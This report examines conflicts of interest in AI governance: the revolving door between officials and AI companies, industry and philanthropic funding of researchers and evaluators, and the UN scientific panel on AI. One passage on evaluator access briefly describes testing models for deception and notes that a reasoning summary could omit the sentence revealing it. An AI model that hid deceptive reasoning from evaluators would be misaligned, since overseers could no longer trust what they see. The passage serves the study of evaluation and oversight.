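The fullest count of officials moving to the AI industry covers only one party. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, searched for senior Biden administration officials who had since gone to work in the industry. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) reports 98 as of 3 August 2026. By 12 August the total was over 100, and its *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) breaks down that total for the largest employers.

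For officials who served under Trump there are only minimum figures for hires made in 2026, from a Chinese news report, Eastmoney's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026).

| Company | Former Biden officials, August 2026 | Former Trump officials hired in 2026, by 9 October |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 22 | at least 3 |
| Anthropic | 14 | at least 2 |
| Meta | 9 | no count |
| Palantir | 3 | no count |

The gap between the columns is weak evidence of the companies' political leanings. Biden's appointees all had to find new jobs in January 2025, while many of Trump's are still in office, and nobody seems to have searched as thoroughly for his former officials.

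The group's total of 100 people relies on a broad definition of the AI industry that includes chip makers, defence contractors, lobby groups, consultancies and venture capital firms. Fewer than half of them work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. A president fills roughly 4,000 political posts, so 100 people would be about 2.5% of that number. The share must be much higher among officials who worked on AI, but no one has published that figure.

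The hires come from across government. OpenAI hired two people from the Commerce Department office that handed out subsidies for chip factories, and a former Pentagon official now runs its national security partnerships with the government. Anthropic hired former members of Biden's National Security Council. Several of these jobs involve selling to the government or working with it on security, so the companies may want people who know how agencies buy software at least as much as those who know how agencies regulate it. None of the former officials named in the group's August article came from the testing centre.

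On the Republican side, Anthropic put Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, on its board in February (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term*, 2026). In September it hired Sihao Huang, who had led the AI team in the White House science office, to run its strategy on computing power. OpenAI hired Thomas Lind, who had handled AI policy for the National Cyber Director. It also hired Ball, who had criticized Burns's removal and was a main author of Trump's AI Action Plan, to lead a team on how AI companies, governments and society fit together (The Next Web, 2026).

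OpenAI recruits from both parties at the state level too. According to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026), its new policy lead for the Northeast is Jessica Schumer, a former Obama official and the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader, and its lead for the Southeast is Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican who once worked for the speaker of Georgia's House. Schumer came from Amazon and Harvill-Childs from Meta, not straight from government, so a rule that applies for a year or two after someone leaves office would not cover people like them.

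Michelle Nie Duncan, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said AI companies have hired Trump's officials partly because the government can refuse to buy from them, label them a supply chain risk or limit their exports. The industry had learned from Anthropic's troubles that good relations with the White House are valuable. She said some officials want to move because they see the companies' stock market listings as a chance to take part in history, and others because they may have more influence over how the world governs AI inside a lab than in a ministry. That last motive is not financial, but it also gives officials a reason to stay on good terms with a lab.

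### What researchers have measured in other fields

No one has measured whether AI officials are more lenient toward companies they hope to join, because there are too few officials and decisions to study. Economists have measured this in fields with thousands of comparable decisions. Some found that officials were more lenient toward prospective employers, and others found that they were stricter.

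The clearest evidence of leniency comes from patents. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied examiners at the US patent office. Examiners mostly can't choose their applications, so one can compare how different examiners treat the same firm. They granted about 13% to 18% more patents to firms that later hired them. If an office normally approved 60 of every 100 applications, that would mean about 8 to 11 extra patents per 100 applications.

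Examiners were also lenient towards other firms that were likely employers but never hired them, and they were most lenient in years when firms were recruiting. Both results count against the innocent explanation that firms hire examiners who already share their view of what deserves a patent. This leniency could happen without anyone making a deal. The patents also seem to have been worse, as later inventors cited them less.

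Credit analysts at rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its debts, and some leave to work for companies they have rated. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia (2016) compared these analysts' ratings with another agency's ratings of the same company over the same period. A real improvement in the company's finances should have raised both agencies' ratings. The departing analysts rated their future employers too generously before they left, but not the other companies they covered. Although these analysts were private employees, their work resembles AI testing more than most regulation does, because analysts and testers both examine a company's finances or product and give a verdict that the company cares about.

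In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. The lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Those who later joined law firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally been tougher in office than their colleagues, by measures including how much of the investors' losses the SEC recovered and whether it charged the chief executive. There was some sign of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

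The likely reason for the toughness is that law firms want formidable lawyers, and government lawyers can show they are formidable by winning cases. But the same pattern would appear if talented lawyers won more cases and got more job offers without trying any harder. So the study is better evidence that the prospect of a job doesn't always make officials lenient than that it makes them work harder.

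Research on financial firms also suggests that they hire former regulators largely for their skill. Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that firms which hired people from their own regulators became less risky soon afterwards. A firm that had secured lenient treatment by hiring a regulator would have had more room to take risks. The result fits better with firms hiring former regulators to help manage risk, although a firm that had already decided to become more careful might also hire one. The result also covers only the period after the hire, so on its own it can't show how the regulator behaved beforehand.

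David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, found that more people left bank regulators for private jobs when enforcement was intense, the reverse of what one would expect if banks mainly rewarded leniency. They suggested that officials may favour complicated rules because their knowledge of the rules then becomes more valuable to employers, a motive they called "regulatory schooling". An AI official with that motive would make rules needlessly hard to follow, which would hurt small developers most.

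The results differ largely because officials differ in what they can do for a future employer and in who can see them do it. A patent examiner makes many small judgments in private, and a firm notices each patent it gets. A credit analyst can help a company by inflating its rating. An SEC lawyer in court faces skilled opponents and a judge, so a weak case would embarrass her in front of the profession, including the firm she hopes to join.

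AI testing has features of both. A tester decides how long to keep attacking a model and whether a result counts as dangerous, and the company may be the only outsider who reads the full report. She also has only a handful of companies to please. In these respects she is like the patent examiner. But AI companies want researchers who are good at finding flaws. A tester who breaks a well-known model's safeguards and publishes the method shows her skill to every possible employer, so the hope of a job is a reason to be tough. This suggests that the conflict is worse where agencies keep test results confidential. That is an inference from other industries, however, and AI companies might still avoid hiring someone whose findings had stopped a product launch.

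A tester's superiors have less chance to show technical skill. They negotiate access to models, advise ministers and decide what to publish, and part of what they can offer an employer is their contacts. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) found that the revenue of American lobbyists who had once worked for a senator fell by 24% when that senator left office. The lobbyists still knew as much about policy, so the loss must have come from the connection. By that logic, the contacts of the former Biden officials at OpenAI and Anthropic are worth less while Trump is president. The companies may be paying for expertise, or, as the Revolving Door Project suspects, for contacts that would regain their value under the next Democratic president.

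All these studies concern people leaving a regulator or politics, so they can't show whether someone like Burns, coming in from a company, would have favoured that company.

### American cooling-off rules

American law mostly limits whom former officials may contact, and leaves them free to take almost any job. Section 207 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code sets the main limits for people who leave the executive branch:

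| Who | What they may not do for a new employer | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Every former official | Try to influence the government on a specific case or contract they worked on | For good |
| Officials who supervised others' work | The same, for cases under their responsibility in their last year | Two years |
| Senior officials | Contact their old agency to seek official action on any matter | One year |
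| Very senior officials, such as cabinet secretaries | The same, and also contact top officials across the executive branch | Two years |

Suppose the head of testing at the Commerce Department's AI centre leaves for OpenAI. The law permanently bars her from representing OpenAI to the government over a testing agreement she negotiated with the company. If she counts as senior, then for a year she also can't ask her old agency for anything on OpenAI's behalf. But from her first day she can tell OpenAI how the centre's tests work, which of her former colleagues are sceptical and how to word a letter to them, as long as someone else signs it. The law bans this kind of behind-the-scenes help only in a few situations, such as trade negotiations.

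The permanent ban in section 207 covers only matters that involve specific parties, so it doesn't apply to general rules. An official could write a testing rule for a handful of frontier developers and lobby against it after leaving government, immediately if she was not senior and after a year if she was. Section 208, the law on officials' shareholdings, should still require her to avoid working on the rule if she owns stock in those developers.

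Whether an official counts as senior often depends on basic pay. The threshold was about $195,000 in 2025, excluding any supplement for living in an expensive city. Many technical experts in government earn less than that and so escape the one-year ban, as do part-time advisers who served fewer than 60 days in their last year. An exception also covers communications that only supply scientific or technical information, if the agency has approved a procedure for them. This exception is reasonable because regulators need to hear from a company's engineers, but in AI a technical briefing on why a model is safe can be the most effective form of lobbying.

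The law restricts officials more before they leave. Once an official is negotiating for a job with a company, section 208 treats the company's financial interests as her own, so she must stay out of matters that affect it. Officials who file public financial disclosures must also report such talks to their ethics office within three working days. But neither rule applies when an official hopes for a job at a company and has not yet been in contact with it, and the patent examiners favoured firms that were merely likely employers.

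President Biden asked more of his appointees, who signed a pledge to stay out of matters involving a former employer for two years after joining the government. The most senior also promised not to help others lobby from behind the scenes for a year after leaving. President Trump revoked the order that required the pledge on his first day back in office. Because each new president can cancel such a pledge, it is a weak safeguard against officials favoring companies they hope to work for several years later.

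### British business appointment rules

Britain's rules look stricter because they apply to the job itself. For up to two years after leaving government, former ministers and senior civil servants must ask for advice before taking a new post. The advice may include a waiting period, usually at least three months for cabinet ministers and the top civil servants, and a ban on lobbying the government for two years after leaving office. Until 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) gave this advice, but it could not punish anyone who ignored it.

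The UK government abolished the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) in October 2025. The prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards now applies the rules on jobs after leaving office to former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission applies them to the most senior officials and special advisers. A former minister who seriously breaks the rules can also be told to repay severance pay. For a cabinet minister this is about £17,000, which is small compared with a senior salary at an AI company. The rules still have no basis in statute.

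One of ACOBA's last cases shows how the two-year lobbying ban works. ACOBA's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025) dealt with the former prime minister's paid job as a senior adviser to Anthropic, one of the companies from which he had obtained a promise of early access to models in 2023. The ban runs from the day a minister leaves office, not from the start of the new job. Sunak left office in July 2024, so his ban ended in July 2026, about ten months after the letter. Ministers who wait two years before joining a company face no ban. By then their contacts in government may have moved on, but their knowledge of how government works will not have faded much.

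Clifford's case exposed a different gap, because the business appointment rules are for people who have left the government and he planned to stay. His chairmanship came under the separate code for board members, and McDonald's letter doesn't mention the appointment rules. The rules cover AISI's engineers, who are civil servants. But below the top grades, a person's own department decides on applications, and many junior staff need to apply only if their work has a clear link to the new job. A department that wants to keep recruiting from AI companies has a reason to be lenient with staff who return to those companies.

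Governments could close some of these gaps by copying each other. Britain could give its rules legal force, as the United States does, and Congress could let an agency make some former officials wait before they take a job. But long waits are expensive for the people AI regulators most want to hire. If an engineer could earn $1 million a year at a company, a one-year ban on working in the industry costs her about that much, and her knowledge of how to train models goes out of date. Many would refuse the government job. A one-year ban on contacting her old agency costs her far less. It also discourages employers who mainly want access, because it makes her contacts less useful to them while leaving her technical skill as valuable as before. It would discourage them more if it also covered advice behind the scenes, although an ethics office would find that hard to police.

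## Funding of researchers, evaluators and expert panels

A government can seek advice outside the AI companies from universities, independent testing organisations or international panels, but experts there may still depend on the companies for grants, computing power, data or access to unreleased models. Most of these experts are not officials, so criminal conflict-of-interest law doesn't apply to them, and a ministry often learns only about the ties they choose to disclose.

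### Company ties in universities

A company can support a professor with a grant, free computing credits, data or a part-time job. The company has usually paid a grant by the time she publishes something it dislikes, but computing credits run out and she has to ask for more. She may be unable to get the data elsewhere, because the company often has the only records of how people use its products. A part-time job may come with shares, which give her the same financial interest in the company as other employees.

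In 2020 Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of AI research with the tobacco industry's funding of health research. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes their central thought experiment, in which more than 10,000 health policy researchers meet in December 2019 to discuss, among other things, the harms of tobacco, and tobacco companies have paid for many of the speakers and much of the conference. The scenario alludes to NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. The Abdallas also found that a large majority of the computer science professors they examined had worked for a big technology company or had received money or an award from one.

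The "at some point" test is loose because it counts a small award from years ago the same as a current salary. The comparison with tobacco also fits some AI research better than the rest. Tobacco companies paid for studies of whether their product killed people, while most computer science papers are about making something work and don't assess its harms. The closest parallel is research on AI's effects on society. An earlier study cited in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) found that 59% of papers on ethical and social questions in top AI journals had at least one author with financial ties to big technology companies.

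Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots. They found that 27.65% had at least one author who listed a company affiliation. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. It was higher at the most prestigious conferences (35% at one of them, EMNLP) than at small workshops (18%).

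Bosten and Kleinberg count every company affiliation as a conflict of interest, which is broader than the usual meaning. Company staff wrote 1,574 of the papers without any academic co-author, and a paper published openly under a company's name doesn't mislead anyone about who paid for it. But their method misses a professor who owns part of a start-up and lists only her university. The ACL, which runs the field's main conferences, did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest, although journals usually do. A researcher might therefore declare a tie in a journal article and omit it from a conference paper.

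Gnewuch and Ruas instead counted papers whose authors thanked a company for funding. Among 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, the share with acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, when their data end. These figures are much lower than those of Bosten and Kleinberg, partly because company employees don't need a grant to write a paper and so have none to acknowledge. Gnewuch and Ruas treat their count as a lower bound, since authors don't acknowledge all support.

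Company-funded papers are also cited disproportionately often. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with public or charitable funding and 2% of papers with no stated funding. Companies funded about 10% of all papers in those years, and public bodies and charities funded about 51%. These figures imply that companies funded roughly 30% of the highly cited papers. An official who reads only highly cited papers will encounter company-funded research about three times as often as one who picks papers at random. The higher citation rate may reflect quality, because companies can choose strong researchers and give them more computing power.

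Undisclosed ties are harder to count, because someone has to compare each paper with its authors' careers. A 2026 study did this for social media papers in leading journals and found that about half had disclosable ties to the industry through earlier funding, joint work or employment. Most of those papers did not mention the ties. The finding is a warning for AI because a few companies control the data used in social media research, and several of them also develop frontier models.

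### How funding can change what researchers find

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers whose views already suit it and doesn't interfere with their work. The former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues described the same thing in AI policy. Such funding can shift the published evidence without anyone changing their mind or acting dishonestly. Suppose, for example, that 100 researchers study whether a product is harmful, and each publishes one paper a year. Half use methods that tend to find harm, and half use methods that tend not to. A company then funds 20 researchers from the second group, enabling each to publish two papers a year. There are now 70 reassuring papers a year and 50 worrying ones, so the reassuring share has risen from 50% to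 58%. If the funded researchers then win promotions and train more students, the gap will grow.

A company can also influence results through the design of studies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the statistical standards in two sets of studies involving Meta. A Meta study of Facebook's benefits for well-being counted a result as significant if the probability of seeing one at least as large by chance was below 10%. Research with Meta on the 2020 American election used a stricter standard. That research found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Trump by 2.6%. The probability of seeing an effect at least that large by chance was 1.5% before correcting for the number of outcomes tested and 7.6% afterwards. The researchers treated the result as not significant, but it would have passed the test used for well-being. Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, but a company could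 apply the stricter standard only where doing so helps the company.

Companies can also decline to publish research. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents that they said showed the company had hidden research on risks to children. Meta responded that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Outside academics can't easily judge such a dispute. Many social media companies gave researchers wide access to their data in the mid-2010s but later restricted it. Frontier AI companies have never offered comparable access to records of how people use their models.

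Researchers in medicine and nutrition have measured how studies' conclusions vary with their funding. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a review of nutrition research which found that studies funded entirely by industry were about seven times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion as studies with no industry funding. Neither Bosten and Kleinberg nor Gnewuch and Ruas tested whether company ties changed what AI papers concluded. Any effect in AI research could differ greatly in size from the effect in medicine, because a claim that a model scores well on a public test is easier to check than a claim about the long-term effects of a diet.

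### The dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by seventeen researchers, argued that policymakers should hold risks to "a high evidentiary standard" before adopting measures that commit them heavily. It appeared around the time of the fight over SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed partly because he said rules should rest on empirical evidence.

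Casper and colleagues objected that five of the seventeen had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. One was the vice president of AI research at Meta. The others had co-founded World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl, companies that Casper and colleagues thought future AI rules might affect. One of the five was Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor who later helped lead California's expert report on frontier AI. Casper and colleagues said the missing disclosures failed to meet the ethical standards of research, because policymakers might have read the article differently if they had known about the ties.

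In October 2024 the article gained a disclaimer: "Several authors have unlisted affiliations in addition to their listed university affiliation." This came with a statement that the article gave only the authors' personal views. Casper and colleagues record no other response, and they considered this one inadequate because it left out the names of the people and companies. Readers could tell that a conflict might exist but would have to look up all seventeen authors' careers to identify it.

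Casper and colleagues are right about disclosure, since listing six companies would have taken one line. But their phrase "conveniently hidden" suggests intent, which goes further than the evidence. Several of the posts were public knowledge, and academics often list only their university on articles out of habit.

The ties are much weaker evidence about whether the article's argument is correct. Casper and colleagues listed no company ties for twelve of the signatories, so an interest in a company can't be the only reason for holding the article's view. The five with ties also had different interests. A costly testing rule could directly affect Meta, which develops frontier models, but might hardly affect the maker of a data-analysis tool. The signatories also supported measures that AI companies might not welcome, such as monitoring and the reporting of incidents, although they did not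 say what regulators should do about them.

Casper and colleagues also object to the article on grounds unrelated to anyone's job. Companies hold much of the evidence about AI risk and have little reason to publish it, so a government that waits for strong evidence before requiring disclosure may never get it. They therefore want governments to start with rules that produce information, such as duties to register models, document risks and report incidents. They find the article's programme too vague to help. Its first milestone, for instance, is a taxonomy of AI risks, and they point out that one already exists.

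To support this argument, Casper and colleagues print recent quotations beside older ones from tobacco and fossil fuel interests, which also called for more research before any action. The similarity shows that a call for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not that this one was, because someone who honestly thought the evidence weak would use the same words. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who asks for more evidence as one group.

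The ties should matter little to a reader who checks the article's reasoning step by step. But few legislators have time for that, and seventeen eminent signatures encourage them to trust the authors' judgment. A phrase like "a high evidentiary standard" leaves a lot to judgment, since the article doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough. A legislator who leaves that decision to the authors needs to know which of them would gain from a high standard.

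### Organisations that test models

Independent evaluators examine frontier models and publish what they find, and governments often rely on their results. An evaluator can depend on a developer for money, access to the model, or permission to publish.

METR, an American nonprofit known for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete, is funded by donations. It has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and free computing credits. Taking no payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the companies for access to their models. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text before publication. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions.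 The disclosure lets readers take these restrictions into account, but they can't tell what METR might have investigated without them.

Restricted access can limit a test even when nobody edits the report. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests whether models deceive people, examined OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. The model reasoned through problems in writing at length, but Apollo's testers saw only a summary of that reasoning. A tester looking for deception would want to read the whole text, because a summary could leave out the sentence that reveals it.

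The clearest case of undisclosed money involves Epoch AI, the research organisation that keeps the list of notable models. In November 2024 Epoch published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch's contract barred it from disclosing the funding until about the time OpenAI announced its o3 model in December, with an impressive FrontierMath score. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train models on them. In January 2025 Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open, and said it was withholding some problems from OpenAI so that it could check the results independently.

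None of this shows that OpenAI cheated on the test. But a benchmark is useful to outsiders only if they can trust that the model has not seen the answers, and for several weeks they did not know they had reason to question this. The secrecy also harmed the mathematicians, some of whom might have refused to help a particular company had they known.

An evaluator that refuses company money can still have a conflict of interest. If an evaluator earns equal fees from five developers and one leaves after a harsh report, the evaluator loses a fifth of its fee income. A nonprofit that charges nothing would lose no income if the same developer cut off its access, but it could no longer test that company's unreleased models, which may be the main reason its donors support it. Both have a reason to keep a developer's goodwill, much as AISI does.

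### Philanthropists with stakes in AI companies

Charitable donors pay for much of the work on AI risk that companies and governments don't fund. Some of these donors have ties to AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who has funded many AI safety organisations, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), invested in the same round. His investment came up in the dispute over Benjamin Buchanan's secondment.

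In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The grant announcement disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. The Amodeis later helped found Anthropic. The announcement presented the grant mainly as a way to influence how OpenAI dealt with safety. Few funders disclose such personal ties, and this disclosure let critics judge the grant for themselves. It also shows how small the field was in 2017, when a foundation that wanted technical advice on AI risk had few people to ask outside the companies it might fund.

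Gifts of shares create a newer kind of tie. In its early years Anthropic offered to match employees' pledges of equity to charity, and its co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 makes these pledges easier to turn into cash. A charity that immediately sells donated shares no longer has a stake in the company's value, but it may hope for another gift from the same donors, whose remaining wealth still depends on the company. A think tank in that position could find it awkward to recommend a rule that would hurt Anthropic, even if no donor mentioned the subject.

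Critics argue that this money favours the view that AI's greatest danger is a future catastrophe, at the expense of research on present harms such as discrimination or surveillance. The donors reply that they chose the subject because others neglected it. Open Philanthropy has long said that it picks causes by how important and neglected they are and how much a donor can achieve, and it began funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed. Moskovitz was reported in 2025 to have moved his Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle so that he would not personally profit from it.

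That answer is fairly convincing about the donors' motives, but it doesn't address the effect on the people they fund. A donor may support research on catastrophic risk out of sincere belief and gain nothing from it, but a researcher whose salary comes from that donor still has a financial reason not to conclude that the risk is small. Industrial selection works the same way when a foundation does the selecting. A government that heard only from researchers with this funding would get a narrower range of views than the field holds, as would a government that heard only from researchers with company grants.

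### The UN's scientific panel on AI

In August 2025 the United Nations set up a 40-member international scientific panel to give all governments an assessment of research on AI. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (Resolution 79/325, 2025). The panel reports on evidence and does not recommend policy. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher, and Maria Ressa, a journalist, co-chair the panel.

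Several members of the United Nations' AI panel work for technology companies. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counted four with main jobs at big American companies. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists people from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, as well as a managing director of the Russian bank Sberbank and a co-founder of the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing. Some also hold academic posts, such as Salesforce's chief scientist, who is a professor at Stanford.

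Only two of the panel's 40 members, those from Google DeepMind and Meta, work for frontier AI companies as usually defined. They can't outvote the other 38, but they could still have a large influence on chapters about how frontier models work, where few of their colleagues have the same direct experience. That experience is also the reason to include them. The European Union, by contrast, bars employees of AI providers from its own scientific panel on AI, along with experts whose contracts with a provider could affect their independence (European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025)). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a middle course, with up to three experts with industry ties in each UN working group.

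Resolution 79/325 relies on disclosure. Candidates had to declare all financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their declarations up to date. No more than two members may share an employer or a nationality. But the resolution doesn't require anyone to publish the declarations, and it sets no rules for handling a member's conflict of interest. Oweke, who had represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text instead. The panel therefore has to write its own procedures.

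The resolution is more open about money, encouraging companies, foundations and governments to support the panel with voluntary contributions "that are made public in the interest of full transparency". The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) thanks four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic group. It does not give amounts or separate cash from help in kind. Whether this satisfies the resolution depends on whether making a contribution public includes giving its size. Readers would reasonably want to know whether a donor paid 5% or 80% of the panel's costs.

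Soon after the report came out, five researchers at Sweden's Umeå University objected that it included no conditions on the donations and no declarations of members' interests. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) said this was "not evidence of capture" but a reason for more openness. They also complained that the report rests many of its claims about AI's abilities on evidence from developers or organisations close to them, despite warning against relying on developers' assessments of their own models. Their examples include the estimate of how fast the length of tasks agents can complete is doubling, the kind of measurement METR is known for.

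The critics disclosed ties of their own. Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. In this small field, the same philanthropic group supported both the panel and a publication that criticised it. The grants did not stop the outlet from publishing criticism that named the fund and called it rooted in technology wealth.

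Tucker and colleagues also asked why the report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the harms of existing systems. They observed that this matches the research interests of some prominent members, though they did not doubt those members' integrity. The *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, does not count such preferences as conflicts. It says a conflict exists when someone could gain directly and materially from a report's conclusions, and it treats a sincerely held view as at most a bias to balance by choosing other authors. The AI panel's resolution defines conflicts more broadly, to include professional and personal interests, so a member may have to disclose something that the climate panel would ignore.

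Governments can also put pressure on panel members. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Members promise not to take instructions from any government or other source, which would include an employer. This rules out direct orders but does little about the slower influence of a salary, shares or a future promotion.

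On 25 September 2026 the British outlet Byline Times alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assesses, under a headline saying that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest (Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*). Under the UN resolution, some members are expected to have conflicts and must declare them, so having a conflict doesn't break the rules. Failing to declare one would be more serious, but outsiders can't check whether any member did so while the declarations are unpublished.

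The July list of donors doesn't settle the matter either, because it covers only money given to the panel, and members may have ties through other organisations. Bengio, for example, is co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to develop safer AI. Its first backers in 2025 included Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's first funding round, and Open Philanthropy, which had given OpenAI its 2017 grant. Bengio has often criticised the leading AI companies, and nothing suggests that these donors influenced the report. The tie would probably not count as a conflict under the climate panel's definition, since it is hard to see what Bengio would gain directly from any particular finding. He would probably still have to declare it under Resolution 79/325, because a professional interest is enough.

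## Whether disagreement about AI risk follows interests

AI experts disagree about how likely the technology is to cause a global catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who put the probability at 99%, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who put it below 1%. LeCun's employer may not explain his answer, since some employees of frontier companies give much higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, another frontier company, wrote in September 2026 that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026).

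### What each interest predicts

Company experts have a financial incentive to play down AI risk. Safety rules cost a developer money and can delay a release, so its staff and shareholders gain if governments think the rules are unnecessary. If this incentive dominates, company experts should worry less than academics, and the difference should be largest on questions where a rule would cost their own employer a lot.

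A company can also gain from warning about danger, because a model that could threaten humanity sounds like one worth paying for. Strict rules may also hurt rivals more than the company that asks for them, since a large developer can spread the cost of compliance over more revenue. A company that only wants publicity is likely to warn loudly and quietly resist binding rules, whereas one that wants to burden small rivals needs the rules to pass and is likely to oppose exemptions for small firms.

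People who dismiss the warnings have interests as well. Venture capitalists with stakes in hundreds of start-ups do better if start-ups face few rules. A company that lets anyone download its models could lose that line of business if the practice were banned. Professors who study discrimination by existing systems compete for grants and attention with colleagues who study extinction risk. Those colleagues would lose their funding if everyone decided the risk was negligible.

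Experts on AI risk have so many interests that a critic can find one to explain any opinion after hearing it. The theory that disagreement follows interests can be tested only if someone predicts which experts will disagree, and about what, before hearing their opinions.

### The accusation of regulatory capture

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described an alliance behind American bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegally while legal shops were shut. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI. In his version, the Baptists are sincere safety campaigners and the bootleggers are company heads who would profit from rules that keep out competitors.

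Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep learning team, made a similar charge in the Australian Financial Review that October. He said that some large technology companies were creating fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, replied that his own departure from Google did not fit Ng's theory, because he had left so that he could speak freely about the danger.

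The best-known accusation came from David Sacks while he was President Trump's AI adviser. In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay that called AI "a real and mysterious creature" (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). Sacks responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly to blame for a frenzy of state regulation that hurt start-ups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

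Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols but exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million. Amodei said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among its most important customers.

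The exemption is good evidence against the claim that Anthropic wanted to burden start-ups, because a company with that motive would want start-ups covered. According to an analysis of the bill by the California State Assembly, the bill's sponsors had raised the threshold from $100 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits to meet opponents' concerns. Anthropic still endorsed the bill, although a company hoping to impose costs on small rivals should have lost interest after those changes.

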